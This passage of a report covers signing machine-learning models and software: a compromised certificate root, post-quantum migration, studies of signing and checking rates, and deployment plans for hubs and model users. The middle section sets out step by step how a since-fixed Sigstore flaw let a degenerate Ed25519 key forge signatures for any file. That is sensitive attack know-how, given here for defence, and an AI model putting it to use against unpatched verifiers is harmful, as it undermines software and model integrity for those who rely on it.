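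After several people had recovered the weak keys, Mozilla removed its trust in the eMudhra root above them, and Google said it would do the same in Chrome. eMudhra estimated that about 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing. They were affected because they depended on the same root, even though they weren't signed with the weak keys, which eMudhra said it had never used to issue certificates to customers. Many of these customers were American universities and research institutions, Elektroniktidningen reports, while eMudhra's website customers outside the United States had all moved to other authorities by early November.

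Nobody knows whether an attacker used the keys in the 17 months before Wayne's report. Biometric Update's *eMudhra cryptographic failure raises questions about digital identity trust* notes that the public certificate logs contain no evidence that one did. But many programs other than browsers accept unlogged certificates, so an attack on those programs might not appear in the logs.

Timestamps can't show which signatures made under such keys are trustworthy. In the Northlake example, signatures made before 1 March were safe because the thief didn't yet have the key. But as Helme points out, eMudhra's keys were effectively public from the day the certificates existed, so there is no earlier period whose signatures verifiers can trust.

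Three of the four browser makers blocked the certificates within about two days, and Microsoft followed on the third day. They could act this quickly because their software regularly checks for updates. Mozilla's Dennis Jackson was more worried about devices and applications that have no reliable way to detect that an authority has revoked a certificate. The owner of an old server or VPN program may never have heard of eMudhra, and that system may go on accepting the eight certificates until someone updates its list by hand.

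### Model loaders without a root programme

Model-loading software is more like those devices than a browser. Suppose a small team maintains a loader that checks signatures against a copy of an operating system's list of authorities. Wayne wouldn't have known to contact them, so they would probably have learned of the problem on 20 October at the earliest. They would then have had to publish a new release and wait for users to install it. Microsoft's systems trusted the two code-signing certificates, so if the loader had copied that part of the list, an attacker could have signed a doctored model that passed any rule that didn't name the expected signer and authority.

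The OMS tool avoids some of this risk because it doesn't trust every web authority by default. With ordinary certificates, the user supplies the root certificate, but then nobody else can withdraw it. If an engineer writes the path to a root certificate into a script, the script will keep using that certificate until she or a colleague changes it.

A loader that accepts models from many publishers needs some of what browser makers have:

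- a root used only for models, so that a failure among website authorities doesn't affect it
- a signed list of withdrawn certificates that expires, so that an attacker can't hide a new version indefinitely
- a public contact for researchers, and someone with the authority to act on a weekend (17 October 2026 was a Saturday).

Sigstore's root already has an update channel, but a site that has saved a fixed configuration file needs a person to watch for withdrawals of trust.

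Withdrawing a root also doesn't stop models that have already passed the check. In the KServe design, a running copy isn't checked again, and the hospital might not restart its translator for weeks. The hospital's workstations accept a model because the security team signed its approval, and that signature stays valid when the publisher's authority fails. The team should record which outside root it relied on for each model. When a root fails, the team can then find the affected models, check them against another source, and withdraw its approval if necessary.

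### The Sigstore certificate that never expired

On 3 December 2026, the software security company Chainguard disclosed a flaw that let an attacker with one stolen login token produce valid Sigstore signatures indefinitely. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, by Dan Lorenc and Alex Tweed, explains that the flaw came from two features, each harmless alone. Lorenc is one of Sigstore's five keyholders.

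The first involved Ed25519, one of the signature algorithms that Sigstore accepts. An Ed25519 signature has two parts, R and S. To check one on a message M, the verifier tests whether

S·B = R + H(R ‖ A ‖ M)·A,

where B is a fixed point and A is the signer's public key. Normally only someone with the private key can find an R and S that fit a particular message. But one point on the curve, the identity, behaves like zero, so multiplying it by any number gives the identity again. If A is the identity, the last term disappears and the test becomes S·B = R. The message no longer matters. Setting S to zero and R to the identity gives a 64-byte signature that passes for every possible file.

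A well-designed system rejects this point as a public key, but Sigstore accepted it. This flaw alone would have given an attacker only a strange certificate that expired after ten minutes.

The second feature was the timestamp. In Sigstore's design, an outside timestamp covers the signature and not the file itself. This is normally enough, because a signature fits only one file, so dating the signature also dates the file. With the degenerate key, one signature fits every file, including those that don't exist yet. The attack would work like this:

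1. The attacker steals a token for Northlake's signing account.
2. Using the token, the attacker asks Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority, for a certificate with the identity point as its public key. Fulcio requires a signature as proof that the applicant holds the key, and the universal signature serves for this too.
3. Within ten minutes, the attacker gets a genuine timestamp on the universal signature.
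4. A year later, the attacker attaches the same certificate, signature and timestamp to a doctored model. The timestamp falls within the certificate's ten minutes, so a vulnerable verifier accepts the model as Northlake's.

Changing Northlake's password after step 3 wouldn't help, because the attacker no longer needs the account.

The attack worked without anyone stealing the keyholders' tokens, Fulcio's private key or the timestamp service's key, and each service signed something genuine. Replacing those keys would therefore have left the flaw in place. Fixing it required new software that rejects the degenerate key. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for Go, Rust and Python the same day. They published the advisory, GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f, in Fulcio's repository.

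Fixing Fulcio stops attackers from getting new certificates of this kind, but an old verifier might still accept one issued before the fix. Users therefore have to update their software. Chainguard names Cosign, sigstore-go, sigstore-rust and sigstore-python among the verifiers that depend on this evidence of time. Programs that include one of these libraries also need the update, and their owners may not know the library is there.

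The model-signing tool is one such program, because it uses Sigstore's Python library for keyless verification. An installation with an unpatched library was probably exposed, although that depends on which evidence of time the tool accepted. Administrators should check the versions of both the tool and the library, since updating one doesn't always update the other. Sites that verify models with a fixed public key were at much less risk, because the attack requires a verifier that accepts a key chosen by the attacker.

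Because the degenerate key has a known value, anyone can search Fulcio's public log for certificates that contain it. A publisher that finds such a certificate under its name can tell users to reject it.

Chainguard found the flaw with its own AI-based testing product, which it has an interest in promoting. Its explanation of why ordinary tests missed the flaw is still plausible, because testing either feature alone would not have revealed it.

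### When the algorithm weakens

A day before Chainguard's disclosure, the NSA had advised operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptographic systems in current use, but it didn't describe the discoveries. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the reactions, including confirmation from UK officials that an undisclosed discovery existed but posed "no immediate threat".

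In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) tried to work out which algorithms were unsafe. The NSA had told operators to look for several kinds of key, and its wording covered P-256 and Ed25519, two very common signature systems based on 256-bit elliptic curves. It left out RSA and the larger curve P-384, which it recommended as a minimum for roots. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He inferred this from the list of keys, in a post he described as hastily drafted, but it is consistent with Google's next move, the announcement on 3 December that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256.

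Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* sets the date at 15 March 2027, a little over three months after the announcement. Visitors to a site that still depends on a P-256 authority will see a full-page warning. Infobae's *Google Chrome dejará de confiar en estos sitios web* (2026) points out that changing only the server's key won't help, because the rule applies to the authorities' keys. The same article cites an analysis by ctlogs.dev, which found that P-256 authorities had directly signed 173.2 million of the 629.3 million website certificates issued in November 2026, or 27.5%. That figure counts certificates rather than websites, and it misses certificates whose only P-256 authority is higher in the chain.

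Sigstore originally fixed P-256 and SHA-256 as the algorithms used throughout its infrastructure, according to *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), a post by Trail of Bits, a security firm that helped change this. If attackers learned to derive a P-256 private key from its public key, they could forge signatures for any signer with a P-256 key without breaking into any system.

Timestamps might not help either. After an ordinary theft, a date from an independent service separates old signatures from forged ones. But if the log or the timestamp service also uses P-256, the attacker can work out its private key and forge the date as well. A timestamp protects old signatures from a broken algorithm only if it uses a stronger algorithm and the publisher obtains it before forgery becomes practical. Adding timestamps to an existing signature could also break an otherwise valid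 bundle in Sigstore's Python library until version 3.6.5 fixed the fault, according to openSUSE's *File python-sigstore.changes of Package python-sigstore*.

For most models, re-signing is simpler. The advisory gives no reason to doubt SHA-256, so the digests in an old manifest remain useful, and the publisher only has to sign the same list again.

Adding a stronger root doesn't protect a loader that still trusts the old one. If a loader accepts both Northlake's old P-256 certificate and a new one with a stronger algorithm, an attacker who can break P-256 can still forge a signature under the old certificate. Valsorda warns that authentication is secure only after verifiers have removed every vulnerable root. An organisation changing algorithms therefore has to install the new root, re-sign the models it needs, and then remove the old root on a fixed date, even if some old models stop verifying.

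### Post-quantum signatures for models

Trail of Bits spent two years helping Sigstore support more than one signing algorithm. Sigstore now has a central registry that defines each permitted algorithm, including the hash function for each type of key. Fulcio and Rekor can accept only some of these algorithms. Users of Cosign, the tool for signing software packages, can choose among them when they create a temporary key.

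The registry matters because a verifier that accepts any algorithm specified in a signature lets an attacker choose the weakest. The Ed25519 flaw also shows the risk of accepting many algorithms. A private Sigstore instance that accepted only P-256 keys should have refused the attacker's degenerate key. Accepting only P-256 would now look unwise for a different reason, so an organisation needs a short list of permitted algorithms and a way to change it.

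Trail of Bits also wrote Go versions of two post-quantum signature algorithms, ML-DSA and LMS, to show that Sigstore could support them. This work is a foundation for signing models but not yet a complete system. For a keyless model signature to resist a quantum attack, the publisher's temporary key, Fulcio's certificates, the logs, any timestamps and the root file all need suitable algorithms. The model-signing tool, which relies on Python code, must also support all of those algorithms.

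Even adding a new kind of key to the shared root can break older software. Sigstore's Python library used to stop with an error if the root contained a type of key it didn't recognise, even one it didn't need. According to openSUSE's record, version 3.6.3 fixed this. Before the keyholders add a post-quantum key, they should find out how many people still run earlier versions.

The choice of post-quantum algorithm is also in some doubt. ML-DSA is the usual choice, and its security depends on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some of these problems. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, quotes the company as saying that the attack beats earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Anthropic still recommended ML-DSA, but said the results lowered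 its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice ML-DSA relies on. More than 20 outside cryptographers agreed that the attack fell far short of breaking the standard, and recommended combining algorithms that rest on different mathematics.

Model publishers can follow that advice more easily than most. The main alternative, SLH-DSA, relies only on hash functions, and Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track* notes that the lattice attack doesn't affect it. Its signatures are larger, though. The smallest standard one takes 7,856 bytes, compared with 3,309 for a mid-range ML-DSA signature and 64 for Ed25519. That is a burden for a website that sends signatures with every connection, but it is negligible beside 30 GB of weights. Model signing already depends on a hash function, because the manifest is a list of digests, so SLH-DSA adds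 little that could fail separately. LMS also relies on hashes, but the signer must never use the same one-time key twice, which is easy to get wrong after restoring a backup.

A publisher that doesn't want to wait for full support can sign each model twice, once with OMS and once with a separate post-quantum tool. Ribose, which makes email encryption software, says it already signs its releases with both kinds of algorithm. The verifier has to require both signatures, since a rule that accepts either one is only as strong as the weaker algorithm. The second signature should stay outside the model's folder, or the OMS tool may reject it as an unsigned file.

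Official deadlines allow more time than Chrome does. A US executive order from June 2026 requires post-quantum signatures on designated high-value federal systems by the end of 2031, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends completing the whole transition by 2035. Google's own target is 2029, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026). A publisher starting a new root now should use at least RSA 3072 or P-384, the sizes the NSA advises, and make sure its verifiers can receive a post-quantum replacement, because verifiers with no update channel will keep whatever algorithm they start with.

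## Signing rates, obstacles and what has raised adoption

Replacing a weak trust root protects people only if the models they use are signed and their software checks the signatures. In 2023, very few models on Hugging Face had any signatures. Most of the detailed evidence about why signing is rare, and what might make it more common, comes from ordinary software.

### How many publishers sign

Schorlemmer and colleagues, who tested the public key servers, also counted signatures on four registries with different policies. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, has required signatures since 2005. Docker Hub makes signing optional but provides a dedicated tool for it. PyPI, the Python registry, played down its PGP signatures from 2018 and stopped accepting them in May 2023. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their commits (saved sets of changes) but had no stated policy on whether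 they should.

The researchers treated these differences as a quasi-experiment. They couldn't assign publishers to registries at random, so they assumed that publishers on all four otherwise behave alike. They kept only packages with at least five versions, and models with at least five commits, between 2015 and 2023. They checked all of these except on Maven Central, which had so many files that they took a random sample. The table gives their results for 2023, with the last column calculated from the two before it.

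| Registry | What publishers sign | Policy | Signed | Valid, among those signed | Signed and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Package files | Mandatory | 97.1% | 72.9% | 71% |
| Docker Hub | Container images | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| PyPI | Package files | Optional until May, then withdrawn | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | Commits | Optional | 0.1% | 23.9% | 0.01% |

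Publishers made 2.02 million commits to the sampled Hugging Face models that year. About 1,240 were signed, and 296 of those passed verification, or roughly one in every 6,800 commits. The researchers couldn't find out why the other signatures failed, because Hugging Face declined to give them its users' public keys.

These 2023 figures are out of date and don't measure how many models have OMS signatures today. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced version 1.0 of the OMS signing tool only in April 2025, so the 2023 count can't include signatures made with it. The count also covers signed changes to a repository, whereas an OMS signature covers a whole release.

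The five-commit rule also excluded about three-quarters of the hub's models from the sample, including any that a publisher uploaded in one go and never changed. The people who upload models may also differ from those who publish Java packages. Schorlemmer and colleagues point out that many model uploaders are researchers, who have little incentive to follow secure engineering practices, so the hub's lack of a policy may not be the only reason for its low signing rate.

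### How automatic signatures inflate the rate

A platform can raise its signing rate by signing on its users' behalf. GitHub uses its own key to sign commits that people make through its website. *Analysis of Commit Signing on Github* (Shittu, Sadik and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this affects the totals, using 16.1 million public commits by 71,694 developers. The sample came from evenly spaced blocks of account numbers across GitHub's whole history.

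About 24% of the commits had signatures. Commits made on the website were only 20.63% of the total, but 96.41% of them had signatures, compared with 5.25% of the rest. The overall rate is the weighted average of the two:

0.2063 × 0.9641 + 0.7937 × 0.0525 ≈ 0.199 + 0.042 = 0.241.

GitHub signed more than four-fifths of the signed commits with its own key. About 89% of the developers had at least one signed commit, but only 5.94% of the 61,364 who had committed from outside GitHub's website had ever signed one of those commits themselves.

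Other samples show similar results. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) covers popular repositories, including some for machine learning, such as TensorFlow's collection of models. A third of all commits had correct signatures, but fewer than a tenth of the commits pushed by actual users did. In *Attributing Open-Source Contributions is Critical but Difficult*, Holtgrave, Friedrich and colleagues examined about 50,000 open-source projects that many others depend on, and found that 95.4% of users had never signed a commit and 72.1% of the projects had no signed commits.

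An automatic signature still shows that the change went through GitHub under a particular account. But an attacker who takes over the account and makes changes through the website gets the same signature and "Verified" badge. If signing required a key kept on the developer's own computer, the attacker could get neither without that key.

If a model hub began signing every upload, its signing rate would rise to nearly 100% in a day, without any publisher changing what they do. That would help users of mirrors, but it wouldn't protect anyone from an intruder in the hub. A hub that reports a signing rate should therefore give two figures, one for its own signatures and one for those that publishers made with identities the hub doesn't control.

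### What stops publishers from signing

Interviews with people who run signing systems help explain the low rates. For *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experienced security practitioners at 13 organisations. Ten of them, at nine organisations, described problems with managing keys, the most common complaint. These included guarding private keys and getting public keys to the people who needed them.

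Five people mentioned a lack of expertise. Three talked about resources, and one of them worked for a company that had to sign hundreds of container images a day and had put considerable engineering effort into a system that could keep up. Four people at large organisations found it hard to get different teams to sign in the same way. Two said that management gave them no incentive to sign.

Keyless signing should remove the main complaint, and the practitioners mostly thought it did. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, by Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, reports what 17 of them said about Sigstore. It draws on the same 18 interviews as the other paper, minus one. Thirteen of the 17 worked at organisations that used Sigstore, and six had moved to it from having no signing tool. Eight praised its ease of use.

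However, they had new complaints. Six raised problems with the public log, mainly that it could expose company information or was hard to use on isolated networks. Six found the documentation lacking. Six mentioned speed or limits on how many signatures the public service would accept, and one of them doubted that the service had enough capacity for their company.

The capacity limit should matter less to most model publishers, who might sign a few large releases a month, but it could matter a great deal to a hub. On Hugging Face, the sampled models alone received about 5,500 commits a day in 2023. A hub that wanted to sign every change would probably need its own Sigstore instance or an agreement with the public one's operators, though it could reduce the load by signing only finished releases.

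The interviewees said very little about monitoring Sigstore's logs, and one who mentioned it called it a burden. That omission is worrying because keyless signing depends heavily on monitoring.

Publishers face further difficulties if they want to record how they made something as well as sign it. SLSA is a framework of increasingly strict levels for build provenance, which is signed evidence of how software was built. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework for Software Supply Chain* (2024) sorts 1,523 GitHub issues, placing 901 under complex implementation and 357 under unclear communication, which mostly concerns documentation. Users of the tools ran into incompatible systems, unexplained errors, and steps that blocked their release process.

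Developers also complained that the tools were too inflexible for work that isn't an ordinary build. Training a model arguably isn't one, since it can run for weeks on a private cluster and no single command produces the result. Model publishers would be wise to start with a plain signature over their files and add provenance later. These complaints come from people who were already trying to use SLSA, though, so they don't show why others never tried.

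Signing for the first time seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Over the period Schorlemmer and colleagues studied, the chance that an image on Docker Hub had a signature was 2.47%, but it rose to 88.30% if an earlier image in the same package had one. On PyPI the figure rose from 1.25% to 42.60%, and on Hugging Face from 0.07% to 15.10%. Some of the increase must come from differences between publishers, since one who cares enough to sign once will probably sign again, so persuading a reluctant publisher to sign one model may not have the same effect.

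Developers on GitHub signed less consistently. Among those who had ever signed a commit made outside the website, half signed 22% or less of such commits, and 42% kept making unsigned commits after their last signed one. The difference is probably because Docker Hub's figure tracks packages, whose release process someone can set up once, while GitHub's tracks people, who may change laptops or forget to sign. If so, model publishers should put signing in the release script rather than rely on whoever uploads the model to do it.

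### What stops users from checking

All 18 practitioners said their organisations signed their final products. Only three said they verified signatures on software from outside suppliers, and all three treated the check as optional. Fourteen said their colleagues had to sign commits, sometimes with exceptions, but only four verified those signatures before building the software. Two, from the same organisation, checked the finished build before deploying it.

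These people had a professional interest in signing. The researchers recruited six of them from the organising committee of a large cloud software conference, and most of the others through personal contacts or recommendations. A random sample of companies would probably check even less.

One engineer whom Kalu and colleagues interviewed said, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen." The practitioners had other ways to judge outside software, such as scanning it for known flaws, rebuilding it from source or keeping an internal copy that they had reviewed. Several also saw little value in a signature from a stranger, whose name doesn't tell an engineer whether to trust the code.

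That objection is weaker for models. A hospital can't read the weights the way it can read source code, and a scanner may miss a backdoor, so it relies more on knowing where a model came from. Many people also want a model from a particular laboratory whose name they recognise. But someone who takes an anonymous volunteer's quantised copy is in the same position as the engineer.

Low signing rates also discourage companies from checking signatures, since almost nothing they download has one, and the lack of checking gives publishers little reason to sign. One interviewee's company had signed its container images from the start and tried to interest customers in the signatures, but as far as the interviewee knew, no customer verified them.

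Publishers and users face different obstacles, so solving one group's problems won't solve the other's. Publishers mostly struggle with keys, tools and time, and better software can help with all three. Users mostly lack a rule for whom to trust and a reason to check, and making the verification command easier doesn't help users who don't intend to run it.

### Mandates, and why many of Maven's signatures fail

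Requiring signatures has produced the clearest increase in signing. Maven Central required them and PyPI did not. Both used PGP, which is inconvenient, but 94.1% of Maven Central's files were signed over the nine years of the study, compared with 1.2% of PyPI's. Since the technology was the same, policy is the most likely cause of the gap. The requirement has not obviously driven publishers away, as Maven Central still held about 500,000 packages. A model hub that acted alone would take more of a risk, because its publishers could move to a rival that didn't require signatures.

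Evidence from changes within a single registry is weaker. In March 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and its signing rate fell over the following months. But Schorlemmer and colleagues' test also found a statistically significant change after that date on Docker Hub, which PyPI's decision should not have affected. Tests like this evidently detect background drift as well as the effects of policy.

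Quality is a separate matter. In the 2023 sample from Maven Central, 27% of the signatures failed, for these reasons:

- 15.0% used a key that had expired by the time the researchers checked.
- 7.3% used a key that the researchers couldn't find on any working key server.
- 4.2% used a faulty or incorrect key.
- 0.7% used a revoked key or had a fault in the signature itself.

(The paper's text puts the total at 24.0%, which doesn't match the breakdown in its own table.)

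A mandate gives publishers a strong reason to attach a signature but only a weak reason to keep it usable. An upload may succeed even if it is signed with a forgotten key that nobody can look up, and the publisher will hear no complaints afterwards if users don't check the signature.

The 72.9% figure somewhat understates the share of valid signatures, since an expired key may have been good when the publisher used it. The researchers found that, among Maven files whose keys had expired, 16.8% had signatures made after the expiry date. If the same proportion held in 2023, counting the signatures made before expiry as valid would raise the share to about 85%. Roughly one signature in seven would still fail through carelessness or bad luck.

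Failures on this scale make strict checking impractical. If a Java program uses ten outside packages and each has an independent 72.9% chance of passing, the chance that all ten pass is 0.729¹⁰, or about 4%. Almost every build would stop with an error, and the developer would soon turn the check off. If she left it on, she would have trouble spotting a real attack among so many false alarms. Checks would fail less often for people who run a single model, but more than a quarter of them would still see a genuine model fail.

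Docker Hub avoided this because its signing tool creates and checks each signature during upload, so publishers can't upload a bad one. The 100% in the table partly results from this design, since Schorlemmer and colleagues could detect only whether a signature was there. They noted that no registry in their study combined a mandate with dedicated tooling, and predicted that a registry with both would have high signing rates and good signatures.

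For models, keyless OMS signatures would prevent most of the failures seen on Maven, because each bundle includes the certificate and evidence of when the publisher signed. Models signed with bare keys would have the same problems as Maven packages. On GitHub, 12.5% of the signatures that developers made themselves failed to verify, and in nearly three-quarters of those cases the developer's key wasn't registered with any account.

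### Signing by default

Signing by default can achieve much of what a mandate does, with less resistance. The GitHub study contains the best measurement of a default's effect. Where GitHub signs automatically, 96.41% of commits have signatures, and 99.92% of those signatures verify. Where developers have to set up signing, the figures are 5.25% and 87.51%. The comparison is imperfect because people use the website for different kinds of work, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

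Package registries have been moving toward provenance by default. npm introduced provenance in April 2023 as an opt-in feature, according to Nesbitt's October 2026 survey. Since July 2025, packages that use npm's trusted publishing have included it by default. PyPI made attestations generally available in November 2024, and its standard publishing tool for GitHub now creates them automatically for projects that use trusted publishing. RubyGems merged a similar change in April 2026.

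The survey describes how each registry's system works but doesn't count the packages that use it, so it can't show how much these defaults have raised the signing rate. A publisher who uploads from a laptop with an ordinary token still gets no attestation. On npm, only builds on GitHub's or GitLab's cloud machines qualify for provenance, even though the registry added a third service, CircleCI, as a trusted publisher in April 2026.

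Few large models are produced on GitHub's cloud machines. A laboratory that trains on its own cluster would need the hub to accept signatures from the laboratory's release system, under an identity that users can recognise. If a hub copied npm's arrangement unchanged, it would mostly cover small fine-tuned models and leave out the models people download most.

Displaying more information about images seems to have raised the signing rate a little. Docker Hub began to show more image details on its website in September 2019, and the signing rate rose from the start of 2020. It was still only 1.0% in 2023, so displaying more information is a poor substitute for making signing the default.

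The hub can also sign everything itself, as NVIDIA does in its NGC catalogue and Kaggle did in the experiment that OpenSSF describes. This is the fastest way to cover a whole catalogue.

### Checking by default

Linux distributions have routinely checked package signatures for decades. According to Nesbitt, Debian and Fedora build packages on their own machines from source code uploaded by a vetted group, then sign them with the distribution's key. Installation programs accept packages signed with that key, so the check happens without users seeing a signature or choosing a signer.

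RubyGems is an example of low adoption where checking is optional. It has long supported signing with certificates, but its installation command checks those signatures only if the user adds an option. According to the registry's own guide, the system is rarely used.

Software that checks signatures by default can also push publishers to sign. One practitioner at an internet services company told Kalu and colleagues that the company signed its programs largely because software platforms would otherwise block them. This is only one person's account, but it fits the incentives for model publishers, who lose nothing today by skipping signing but would lose users if software refused to load unsigned models.

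Linux distributions can rely on one key because a limited group decides what goes in, so their approach won't transfer directly to a hub where anyone can upload. With thousands of publishers, the client also needs a record of who should sign each model. A hub could start with accounts whose owners it has verified, and have the client store the expected signer for each.

### Laws, official guidance and buyers

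Official bodies have recommended signing for years. NIST, the US standards agency, published a paper on code signing in January 2018, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued guidance on supply-chain attacks in April 2021. An executive order on software security followed in May 2021, a few months after the SolarWinds attack became public. Holtgrave and colleagues also cite a form that CISA released in March 2024 for suppliers to attest to their security practices. The form treats software provenance as a prerequisite for a secure supply chain. These documents all cover software in general. A company could apply them to models, but they don't address problems such as quantised copies or weights stored apart from their templates.

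This guidance seems to have had little effect on open registries. Schorlemmer and colleagues saw no discernible change in signing after the SolarWinds attack or the government measures that followed it. The signing rate on Docker Hub hardly changed even after an April 2019 attack on the registry, which left more than 100,000 users having to secure their accounts.

That result mainly shows that news and advice don't persuade volunteers to sign. Most people who publish free packages don't sell to the US government, so the executive order didn't require them to sign. A binding rule can still work, as Maven's did.

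The interviews covered companies, which are more exposed to regulation, but the answers were similar. Nine practitioners from five organisations said that standards and regulations had influenced their use of other measures, such as lists of a product's components, but only two of the nine linked that influence to signing. In 2025, Kalu, Singla and colleagues wrote that national regulations did not force companies to follow secure practices. Past failures had also made little difference, and only one practitioner reported that an incident had changed how the team signed.

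One company was an exception and made signing a very high priority. A senior executive there had to attest that the software it released was what the company claimed, and an employee said the executive could be sued personally if that turned out to be false. Personal liability may lead companies to sign when general advice doesn't, though a single case is weak evidence.

Buyers could act sooner than legislators. A hospital that pays for a model can require in the contract that the supplier sign every release with a named identity, and can refuse delivery if verification fails. This doesn't affect models that people download for free, because there is no purchase contract.

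### Which step limits protection

A signature protects a download only if the model has one, the signature is valid, and something checks it. Write s for the share of downloads in which the model has a signature, v for the share of those signatures that are valid, and c for the share of downloads with valid signatures in which software checks the signature and blocks a failure. The protected share is

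P = s × v × c.

The values in this table are invented, although the first two columns of figures are loosely based on the registries above.

| Situation | s | v | c | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary signing, checked by hand | 1% | 75% | 5% | 0.04% |
| Mandatory signing with the same tools | 97% | 75% | 5% | 3.6% |
| Mandatory signing, with bad signatures rejected at upload | 97% | 99% | 5% | 4.8% |
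| The same, with checking by default | 97% | 99% | 90% | 86% |
| Checking by default, but voluntary signing | 1% | 75% | 90% | 0.7% |

Raising any one of the three to 100% divides P by that factor's current value. In the second row, perfect validity would improve protection by a third and universal signing by about 3%, while universal checking would multiply it by 20. A hub in that position should focus on the client software. In the last row, checking is already common, and the signing rate limits protection.

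The last row also understates the problem. A client that blocked every model without a valid signature would refuse more than 99% of downloads, and users would soon switch it off. A client that let unsigned models through would avoid this, but an attacker could then bypass the check by removing a model's signature. So signing has to become common before blocking is practical.

The shares should be of downloads, not of models. If a hub has 100,000 models and only 1,000 are signed, but those 1,000 account for 60% of downloads, then s is 60%, not 1%. Persuading publishers to sign the most popular models would therefore do far more good than persuading them to sign the same number chosen at random.

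P covers only models altered after signing, not malicious releases by the right signer. A check should count towards c only if it also compares the signer with the one the user expects.

### An order of deployment for a hub

The evidence favours making signing easy before making it compulsory, and getting signatures to work before letting software block models that lack them. A hub could proceed like this:

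1. **Let outsiders verify.** Store OMS signatures beside the models and publish whatever certificates or keys users need to check them, so that nobody has to rely on the hub's badge.
2. **Sign during upload by default.** Build signing into the upload tool, using an identity that the publisher holds outside the hub wherever possible. Verify each new signature before accepting the files, so that a bad one never reaches users.
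3. **Start with the most downloaded publishers.** Help them to add signing to their release scripts, and record the expected signer for each.
4. **Check in the download client, with warnings only.** Publish the signing, validity and checking rates, and keep the hub's own signatures separate from the publishers'.
5. **Require signatures on new releases.** By this stage most publishers should already be signing without much effort. The hub can add its own signature to older models whose publishers have disappeared, with a label that makes clear who signed.
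6. **Block failures by default.** Begin with publishers who have agreed to sign everything, since a missing signature from one of them is a strong sign of trouble. Extend the rule to all new releases once genuine models rarely fail.

The hub should set a threshold for the last step in advance. If one genuine model in 1,000 fails verification, a user who downloads a model every week will see a false alarm about once in 19 years. At Maven's rate of 27%, the user would see one about once a month.

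Steps 2 and 5 could shut out people who can't or won't use an accepted login. A student who publishes under a pseudonym can still sign with an ordinary key, as long as the hub accepts such keys and the upload tool manages the key. Users could then tell that the next release came from the same person without learning the student's name.

### An order of deployment for an organisation that uses models

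An organisation doesn't have to wait for hubs or publishers, because it can sign the models it approves, as the hospital does. Even if only 1% of the models outside have signatures, every model on its own machines can have one. A reasonable order would be:

1. **List the models in use.** Record where each came from, its digest, and who ought to have signed it. Many organisations will find models that nobody remembers installing.
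2. **Bring new models in through one place.** Check the publisher's signature there if one exists. If it doesn't, compare the digest with one on the publisher's own website, or record that the origin is unconfirmed.
3. **Sign each approved copy.** Use a key or identity that the people who run the models can't use themselves.
4. **Turn on automatic checks in warning mode.** Run them for long enough to include a normal round of updates, and fix whatever fails.
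5. **Block models without a valid approval.** Do this one team at a time, and name someone who can approve an exception quickly. If exceptions take a week, staff will find a way around the check.
6. **Ask suppliers for signatures.** Put the requirement in new contracts, and give preference to publishers who sign when two models are otherwise equally good.

This order puts checking first because the organisation controls it completely. The hospital with ten publishers could finish the first five steps even if only three of the publishers signed their models. For the other seven, it would still depend on a website or the hub for evidence that the file it approved was the one the publisher released.
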